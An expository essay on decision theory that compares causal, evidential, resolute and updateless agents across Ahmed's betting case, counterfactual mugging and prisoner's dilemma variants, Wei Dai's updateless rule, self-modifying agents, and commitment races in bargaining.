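A causal agent can abandon its plan even when it learns nothing, so updating cannot be the whole explanation. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, by Schwarz, discusses an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent, empty one. The opaque box holds $100 if a highly reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Before seeing inside, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25.

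| Choices | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

At the second stage, the agent trusts the predictor and bets on "accurate". Suppose it is confident at the first stage that the predictor expected one box. Knowing how it will bet, it takes one box and expects $125, since taking two would leave it with $25. But the plan in the last row pays $50 more, whatever the predictor expected. Every plan that includes the bet on "accurate" is worse than some other plan whatever the predictor expected, so a causal agent that could choose a whole plan would not bet on "accurate". An evidential agent has no such conflict, because it regards the first row as the best plan and carries it out.

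Ahmed argues that this undermines the main reason for taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, that it always pays $1,000 more. Schwarz disagrees because he thinks the agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choice like another person's. The agent's choices can then each be the best available and still lead to a bad result, just as two players in a prisoner's dilemma each do better by defecting but would both do better if they cooperated. In his view, comparing whole plans wrongly assumes that the agent controls several choices at once.

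A variant of the example in which the agent may also toss a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee supports him. Schwarz's causal agent could then rationally plan to toss the coin and bet on "inaccurate". If the predictor is equally likely to guess either way, that plan yields $75 on average, while the agent that chooses stage by stage still gets about $125.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

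The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is meant to be a case in which the agent loses by refusing to pay, whether the coin lands heads or tails. A perfect predictor tosses a coin, announces the result and asks for $100 either way. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid had the coin landed on the other side. Refusal should be harder to defend here on the grounds that the agent on tails has different interests from the agent on heads, since both lose by it.

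| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent that never pays is $9,900 worse off than one that always pays, whichever way the coin lands. This comparison doesn't require averaging over branches or giving up money for a self that doesn't exist.

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* changes the amounts. The predictor asks for $1, and if it predicted that the agent would refuse had the coin landed the other way, it does $1 million of damage to the agent. It seals the prediction in an envelope before making the request. One commenter said he would refuse because his counterfactual self does not exist and so cannot be punished. This misreads the problem, because the predictor does the damage in the actual world. The original version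 is the cleaner test because, as another commenter pointed out, the new one replaces an offer with a threat, and some people who would accept the offer think one should never give in to threats.

Even so, it does not show that an agent must give up separability. An evidential agent that has updated on heads may still pay, because paying is evidence that it would also have paid on tails. With the original amounts, it pays if doing so raises the probability that it would have paid on tails by more than one percentage point. As in Newcomb's problem, it pays for the sake of money it will receive in the actual world. Asking for $100 after heads and $200 after tails might weaken the evidence, since an agent that pays the smaller sum need not pay the larger. But the agent will still pay unless the evidence disappears almost completely.

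A causal agent refuses to pay in every version, because it regards the prediction as already made and so thinks paying can only cost it money. It accepts that agents who pay end up richer, but, as in Newcomb's problem, it doesn't see this as a reason to change its mind. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma therefore divides causal from evidential agents. Nesov's counterfactual mugging instead divides agents that update from agents that don't, because after tails, no link between the agent's choice and the prediction, however strong, can bring the agent any money.

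## Precommitment and updateless choice of policy

Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying $100 on tails has an expected value of $4,950, but an agent that has updated on tails refuses to pay. To secure that expected value, the agent can bind itself before the toss, resolve beforehand to pay and then follow through, or keep ranking policies by its prior even after seeing the coin. Only the last option works for an agent that first hears of the arrangement when the predictor asks for the money.

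### Four ways of facing the predictor

Precommitment means acting early to remove or penalise a later option. Suppose that, before the predictor has studied the agent, the agent hears of the arrangement and leaves $101 with a lawyer who will keep the money if the agent refuses to pay on tails. After tails, refusing costs $101 and paying costs $100, so the agent pays. The predictor can foresee this, so the deposit secures the $4,950.

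A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best option given that prediction. Without a lawyer to bind it, the agent foresees that it will refuse, so it expects nothing from the predictor. With a lawyer, it would pay a fee of up to $4,950 to be bound, much as the sophisticated agent at Raiffa's urn paid to remove the gamble. Sophisticated choice therefore recommends precommitment when the agent can bind itself.

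A resolute agent doesn't need the lawyer. It plans to pay and later pays because it adopted that plan. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior and acts on it regardless of what it has since observed, even if it had never considered the problem before.

| Way of choosing | Hears of the arrangement before the prediction | First hears of it after tails | What it requires |
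|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | Leaves the deposit, then pays | Refuses | An earlier moment and a means of binding |
| Sophisticated, with no means of binding | Expects to refuse, and refuses | Refuses | A forecast of its own choices |
| Resolute | Plans to pay, and pays | Refuses | An earlier plan |
| Updateless | Pays | Pays | A prior |

Nesov's agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin lands tails, so it pays only if it is updateless. A resolute agent could try to follow the plan it would have made if asked earlier, but it would then be choosing as an updateless agent does.

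Machina's rule also includes unrealised branches in the comparison, but an agent following it would still refuse to pay. After tails, the agent treats the result of the heads branch as fixed at some C, so it compares ½(−$100) + ½C with ½($0) + ½C and prefers the second. An updateless agent lets C depend on its policy, so C is $10,000 if the policy is to pay and $0 if it is to refuse.

### Should a theory serve agents that cannot bind themselves?

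An expected-utility maximiser could blame its losses on its inability to make binding commitments. Meacham examines a defence of this kind by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argued in 2004 that if a decision theory leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the theory.

In one of their examples, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple and has utility 1/2, the next has utility 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any one piece adds to her total and doesn't affect whether she takes infinitely many of the others. So she takes every piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first 100 pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

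Arntzenius published a case in 2008 that involves updating, which is not the source of Eve's trouble. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An evidential agent prefers the Red Sox whichever it hears, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. It therefore backs the Red Sox ten times and expects to lose $7, while a causal agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

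An evidential agent that could bind itself before the announcements would commit to betting on the Yankees. An updateless agent bets on the Yankees without binding itself, because under the prior, always betting on them has an expected value of $0.70 a game and always betting on the Red Sox has one of −$0.70. The updateless agent therefore bets as the causal agent does here, but in Newcomb's problem it takes only the opaque box, as the evidential agent does.

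Meacham rejects the defence because giving an agent the power to bind itself changes its options and so changes the problem. Pointing out that the agent would do well in the changed problem does not excuse the theory's advice in the original one. It would be an excuse if every theory gave equally costly advice to agents that cannot bind themselves. But Meacham describes one that doesn't, which he calls "cohesive decision theory". It ranks complete strategies by

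value of a strategy = Σ P₀(w, given the strategy) × u₀(w)

where P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, and the sum runs over possible worlds w. The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. These are the acts it would have bound itself to perform, and it needs neither willpower nor an earlier plan to perform them.

The excuse also fails for a weaker reason. If a theory recommends that agents buy a binding device whenever they can, it implies that they would do better by acting against its later recommendation. A causal or evidential theorist can accept this and still hold that the later recommendation is correct when it is made, as they already do in the case of the transparent boxes.

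### Wei Dai's rule

Dai (2009) had proposed a closely related rule online in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai imagines an agent that is a computer program with access to its own source code. Its input contains all its memories and observations, and it must choose an output. For each possible output, Dai asks what would happen, in every possible world the agent has preferences about, if the agent gave that output on that input.

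The agent keeps its prior probabilities instead of setting some to zero and rescaling the rest. Possible worlds where it never receives this input and nothing depends on its answer add the same amount to the value of every option, so it can leave them out of the comparison. In counterfactual mugging, however, the branch where the predictor pays does depend on the agent's answer, so the agent includes that branch in the comparison and pays when asked.

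The rule still lets the agent learn. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent states a probability of red before each draw. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. A policy assigns a probability of red to every possible history of draws. Under the policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls, the agent always states the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. It begins with 1/2, then states 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated by Bayes' rule would give the same probabilities.

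This first version chose an output only for the input the agent had received, which can stop the agent from coordinating with itself. Suppose it sees a coin land and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If it thinks it would have chosen $20 in that case with probability r, choosing $20 is worth 20r and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − r). It therefore picks $10 whenever r is below one third, so if it expects to pick $10 whichever way the coin lands, it will.

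In February 2010 Dai corrected the fault by having the agent choose a complete mapping from observations to actions:

π* = the policy π with the largest Σ P(outcome, given π) × u(outcome)

after observation o, do π*(o)

P is the prior. The observation o appears only in the second line, where the agent looks up its policy's action for o. In the coin example, the agent now compares four policies. Choosing $20 on both sides is worth $20, choosing $10 on both is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so it always chooses $20.

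McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states this version formally and points out that once the agent has found the best mapping, it need not calculate any more expected utilities. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai's August 2009 post describes the first version of updateless decision theory but does not use that term.

### Copies, vaccines and independence

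Dai came to the rule through a doubt about the independence axiom, set out two months earlier in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world, like that of the absent-minded driver at an exit. Independence says that an agent's ranking of A and B does not depend on the outcome C it would otherwise have received. Dai found this reasonable when A and C belong to different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. But if A happens to someone in one room and C happens to a copy of them in the next, both outcomes are actual and each can affect the other's value.

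In Dai's example, somebody copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives the person who presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Exactly one of the vaccines works, but you have no idea which, and you want at least one of you to receive it. Since you and the copy will press the same button, buttons A and B each succeed half the time, while button C always succeeds.

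For the person in the room, button C gives an even chance of vaccine A or vaccine B, yet it is better than either. This resembles the preference of Machina's mother for tossing a coin over giving the treat to one of her children. Here too, the violation of independence disappears once the consequences are fully described. If the consequence of button A is "we both get vaccine A", you are maximising the expected value of what happens to the two of you together. Dai recognised this and noted that the probability of being the original then has no role in the decision.

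Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade. Suppose a coin toss decides whether agent A or agent B will exist, and each can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other values. A's values and B's values each get half a unit on average if each agent serves itself, but 1.5 units if each serves the other. Nesov concluded that an agent should compare whole strategies and play its part in the best one. Dai's rule appeared two months later.

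Another commenter denied that possible worlds can trade and said that one should keep the $100, because the game is over by the time the predictor asks. The vaccine example does not answer this objection, because the agent there cares about two people who both exist, whereas the payer in counterfactual mugging gives up money for the sake of a branch that did not occur. In extending the example to counterfactual mugging, Nesov therefore assumes that separability should be rejected.

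### What a self-modifying agent would choose

A more ambitious argument is aimed at agents that still update. An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure, and that expects to meet predictors, can foresee that updating will lose it money. By its own present standards, it should therefore replace its procedure with one that earns more. If ordinary decision theories recommend their own replacement, the argument goes, an agent might as well start with the replacement. This matters to people who build AI systems, because a system with an incentive to rewrite itself may make a mistake in doing so.

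The argument is sound for future cases, but the procedure the agent would install depends on the decision theory it uses when it rewrites itself. If a causal agent knows that one predictor studied it yesterday and another will study it tomorrow, it will think that a new procedure can influence only tomorrow's prediction. It will therefore install a procedure that pays tomorrow's predictor and refuses yesterday's.

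| When the agent rewrites itself | Causal agent installs | Evidential agent installs | Updateless agent already follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction and the toss | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the prediction, before seeing the coin | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After the prediction and after seeing tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

An evidential agent also treats its new procedure as evidence about yesterday's prediction, so it refuses only once it has seen tails. Each agent makes itself updateless only from the date of the change onwards, and keeps its old verdicts on everything it regarded as settled by then.

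Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born. An agent that follows causal decision theory cannot precommit early enough to influence the predictor, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A comment under Dai's post suggests instead that an AI system should do whatever its designer would have put in a giant table listing the best output for every possible input. This gives the right answer for counterfactual mugging if the designer wrote the table before the prediction. But the same discussion includes a case that limits the suggestion, in which two people each design a system and the systems then play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. If the designers think it rational to defect against each other, they should build systems that defect. The table's entries therefore depend on the designer's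 decision theory, and a designer who follows causal decision theory would also enter "refuse" for predictions made before the work began.

The argument from self-modification therefore supports updateless behaviour towards future predictors and future evidence. A different argument is needed to show that Nesov's agent should pay when it first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

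### Does updateless choice violate independence?

After the 2026 essay in defence of resolute choice, work by the same author separated several questions that discussions of decision theory tend to mix. One is how to score a prospect once the agent knows its probabilities and outcomes. Another is which prospect belongs to each option, which depends on what the agent supposes when considering that option. A third is how choices made at different times should fit together.

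Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, is mainly an account of what an agent should suppose when it evaluates a choice. The agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output, and it lets everything that depends on that output vary, including any prediction based on a model of the procedure.

| Theory | How it scores a prospect | What the agent supposes | How choices at different times fit together |
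|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, as usually applied | Expected utility | That it imposes the act from outside | It chooses afresh at each node |
| Evidential, as usually applied | Expected utility | That it learns it will perform the act | It chooses afresh at each node |
| Functional | Expected utility | That its decision procedure gives another output | The rule for a single choice leaves this open |
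| Updateless, Dai's 2010 version | Expected utility | That it has another policy | It applies one policy, chosen by the prior |
| Resolute and risk-weighted | Risk-weighted utility | Left open | It carries out its earlier plan |

Dai's agent ranks policies by expected utility, so its preferences over policies satisfy independence. Suppose the predictor appears only with probability λ, and otherwise the agent gets a fixed amount N. Paying is then worth 4,950λ + (1 − λ)N, and refusing is worth (1 − λ)N. Paying is better for every N and every λ above zero, as independence requires.

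The agent violates only separability, not independence. Somebody who watched only its acts might think it violates independence, because it pays the predictor after tails but would not pay a stranger who offered nothing. But independence does not apply to that comparison, because what happens after heads depends on the agent's policy.

Randomised policies can mislead an observer in the same way. The absent-minded driver gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues, but he averages 4/3 if he randomises separately at each exit with the best odds. He seems to value a mixture of the two policies above either one, which expected utility forbids. A true mixture would choose between the policies with a single toss in the bar, and at the same odds it would be worth only 2/3. Randomising at each exit is worth more because it gives him a chance of getting home, which neither policy does.

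Updateless choice doesn't require expected utility, however, because an agent could use its prior to choose a policy but score policies by a different rule. The later essay that separates these questions applies this to a version of counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, a cost of $100 and a prize of Z.

| How the agent scores the policy | It pays if Z is above |
|---|---|
| Expected money | $100 |
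| Expected logarithm of wealth, starting from $1,000 | $111.11 |
| Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p², linear in money | $300 |

With a prize of $250, the first two agents pay, but the risk-weighted one refuses because it is cautious about an even gamble. All of them ignore the result of the toss when they choose. Someone can therefore accept either updateless choice or independence while rejecting the other. Ordinary evidential and causal agents, for example, accept independence but reject updateless choice.

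### Why obey an old prior?

A critic of the rule might object that a reasonable agent that knows the coin landed tails would use that knowledge. Meacham replies that this objection is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities, the critic has assumed the theory in dispute. If it means following the strategy that is best by one's initial probabilities, the agent is already being reasonable. Meacham thinks we should accept a decision rule because it gives the right advice in particular cases.

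That standard helps less in counterfactual mugging than elsewhere, because people disagree about the case itself. Many find it obvious that one should pay the driver after being rescued from the desert, but much less obvious that one should hand over $100 after losing the coin toss. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz disputes the standard even in cases where following the policy makes the actual agent richer. He maintains that the rational choice is to take both boxes when they are transparent. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent.

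Philosophers who defend resoluteness have met a similar complaint. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that a rational agent can act against what it prefers from its current perspective. Some hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. This doesn't help Nesov's agent, which made no earlier decision to keep. Others evaluate ways of deliberating separately from acts, and hold that an agent may act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it would prefer another act. This could apply to Nesov's agent, since a habit of choosing by the prior is worth having before the toss. But a critic can grant that the habit is worth having and still call this particular payment a mistake.

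*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes treating the issue as cooperation with one's past self, which lies outside decision theory proper. This makes paying easier to understand, but also optional. A person may have reasons of loyalty to an earlier self, as to a friend, but someone who lacks that loyalty and refuses to pay has not made an error about expected utility.

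One participant in an online discussion suggested that people might care somewhat about worlds they are not in, though less than about their own. Suppose that after tails the agent values a dollar on the heads branch at w times a dollar in its hand. With the usual prize of $10,000, it pays if w is above 0.01. With a prize of $101, it pays only if w is above 0.99. An agent with partial concern for the other branch can therefore have reason to pay in the standard problem without being fully updateless.

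But it does not restore dynamic consistency. Before the toss, the agent wants to pay for any prize above $100. If w is one half, it will change its mind after tails whenever the prize is between $100 and $200. To avoid every reversal, it must care about the unrealised branch exactly as much as it did before the toss.

### How early is the prior?

The rule also requires a prior from a particular time, much as Machina's rule required a starting point for the tree. Meacham considers using the agent's first probabilities, but objects that this choice seems arbitrary. He prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. He also mentions the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

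Whether a decision rule uses an agent's first probabilities or its ur-priors can affect what the agent does. Meacham imagines an agent born knowing what is in Newcomb's boxes. The agent was never in a state of ignorance from which it could have preferred to take only one box, so it takes both under a rule based on its first probabilities. Under a rule based on ur-priors, which leave out the inborn knowledge, it takes only one. But philosophers disagree about whether all agents should have the same ur-priors.

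The prior must also include probabilities for which predictors the agent might meet. Suppose a second predictor rewards people for refusing Nesov's. If the prior probability of meeting the second predictor instead is above about one third, an updateless agent refuses Nesov's predictor even when it knows for certain which one it has met. The agent uses that knowledge to look up which act its policy prescribes, but it still ranks policies by the prior, which includes the chance of meeting the second predictor.

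This answers the charge that a payer uses its knowledge of the predictor while ignoring its knowledge of the toss, since an updateless agent treats both the same way. But it also means that an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging only if, in its prior, predictors who reward payers outweigh those who punish them. Schwarz considers "Newcomb's Revenge", his reversed version of Newcomb's problem, completely analogous to the original. An updateless agent can treat the two problems differently if it has grounds for thinking one kind of predictor is more common, but those grounds have to be in its prior.

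### When the prior is wrong

Bayesians usually worry little about a poor prior because evidence tends to correct it, and much of this reassurance applies to updateless agents too. In Dai's urn example, the best policy responds to the draws exactly as Bayes' rule would, and an updateless agent with a mistaken opinion about the balls could learn from the draws as a Bayesian does.

The policy that is best by the agent's prior can differ from what the agent would choose after updating when its payoff in one possible world depends on what it would do in another. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 5% chance to a predictor who pays $10,000 to anyone who would burn $100 in a world without predictors. The policy of burning the money has an expected value of 0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 = $405. An agent that follows this policy burns $100 even after establishing beyond doubt that its world contains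 no predictors.

Suppose too that the 5% prior was careless and 0.5% would have been sensible. At 0.5%, the policy would have been worth −$49.50. An updating agent with the same careless prior loses nothing, because it stops considering the predictor once it learns that none exists. The updateless agent keeps ranking policies by the original 5%, so nothing it learns corrects the error.

A defender can reply that the policy was good by the agent's own prior, and that anyone who calls the figure careless is using a different prior. This is true, but it does little to reassure a designer who doubts that any prior written in advance will treat such remote possibilities sensibly. The designer could let the agent update on evidence as usual for a year before it becomes updateless. The agent will then make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it will also refuse every predictor that would have paid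 only in a world the agent ruled out during that year. That seems a reasonable tradeoff if such predictors are rare, and it leaves the agent with a rule close to the one a self-modifying evidential agent would install.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

A predictor could replace the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some remote digit of π is even. An agent that has not calculated the digit may give each answer a probability of one half and want to be an agent that pays. If it then calculates the digit and learns that the predictor will ask for money, it faces counterfactual mugging again. To still pay, it must rank its policies by a prior that treats the digit as unknown. But an agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and obeys the ordinary laws of probability must give probability zero to a false statement about a digit. The prior therefore cannot be a standard probability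 distribution, and the agent needs a way to decide which mathematical facts to count as unknown.

The difficulty arises even with an ordinary coin. If the agent is a program, its output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program in fact pays, then when it considers refusing, it supposes something as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. The rule requires it to assign probabilities to what would follow from refusing, including what a predictor who had studied the program would have concluded.

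Dai did not claim to have solved this. In the 2009 post, Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities, and described maximising expected utility over mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. In a 2026 comment, Dai still considered the problem open. Updateless choice is precise in simple cases, where everyone agrees on how the prediction depends on the policy, but it is not yet a complete decision procedure.

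Comparing every policy can also require a great deal of calculation. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two acts has 1,024 possible histories and 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, a number with more than 300 digits. Dai described an exhaustive search for simplicity and expected a real agent to find the best output by a cleverer method. When payoffs in one branch do not depend on what the agent would do in another, updating and then choosing the best act is one such method, because it yields the same policy.

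### Racing to commit first

Commitment can also influence other agents that respond to one's policy, even if they are not reliable predictors. Chris_Leong, in *Pre-Commitment*, notes that an agent with a credible commitment can force others to act differently. Suppose Alice threatens to take revenge if Bob steals $20 from her, though revenge would cost her another $50. Bob steals with probability 1% if he knows that she carries out her threats, and with probability 60% otherwise. On average, a policy of revenge costs her $0.70, while letting the theft go costs her $12. Once Bob has stolen, revenge only adds to her losses, so an agent that updates will not take it, whereas an updateless agent will, which gives Bob a reason not to steal.

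Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means that each player's strategy must still be best at every point the game could reach. An updateless agent need not meet this requirement. That can be an advantage against an opponent who adapts, but is dangerous when both sides reason in the same way.

Suppose two agents must divide $100. Each names a demand, and if the demands add up to more than $100, both get nothing. One agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will find out its policy and settle for what is left. Demanding $90 then has an expected value of $72, which is more than the $50 from an even split. If the other agent reasons the same way, both demand $90 and get nothing. Each also had a motive to fix its demand before learning anything about the other, because an agent that waits to see its opponent's demand may find that its best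 response is to accept $10.

An updateless agent can choose a more flexible policy, such as demanding half and refusing anything less from an opponent that has committed to taking more than half. The choice still depends on the probabilities its prior assigns to other agents' policies, and their choices depend in the same way on their priors about its policy. Under Dai's rule, the agent maximises expected utility given those probabilities, but the rule does not specify them, so two agents with different priors can each follow it correctly and still make incompatible demands.
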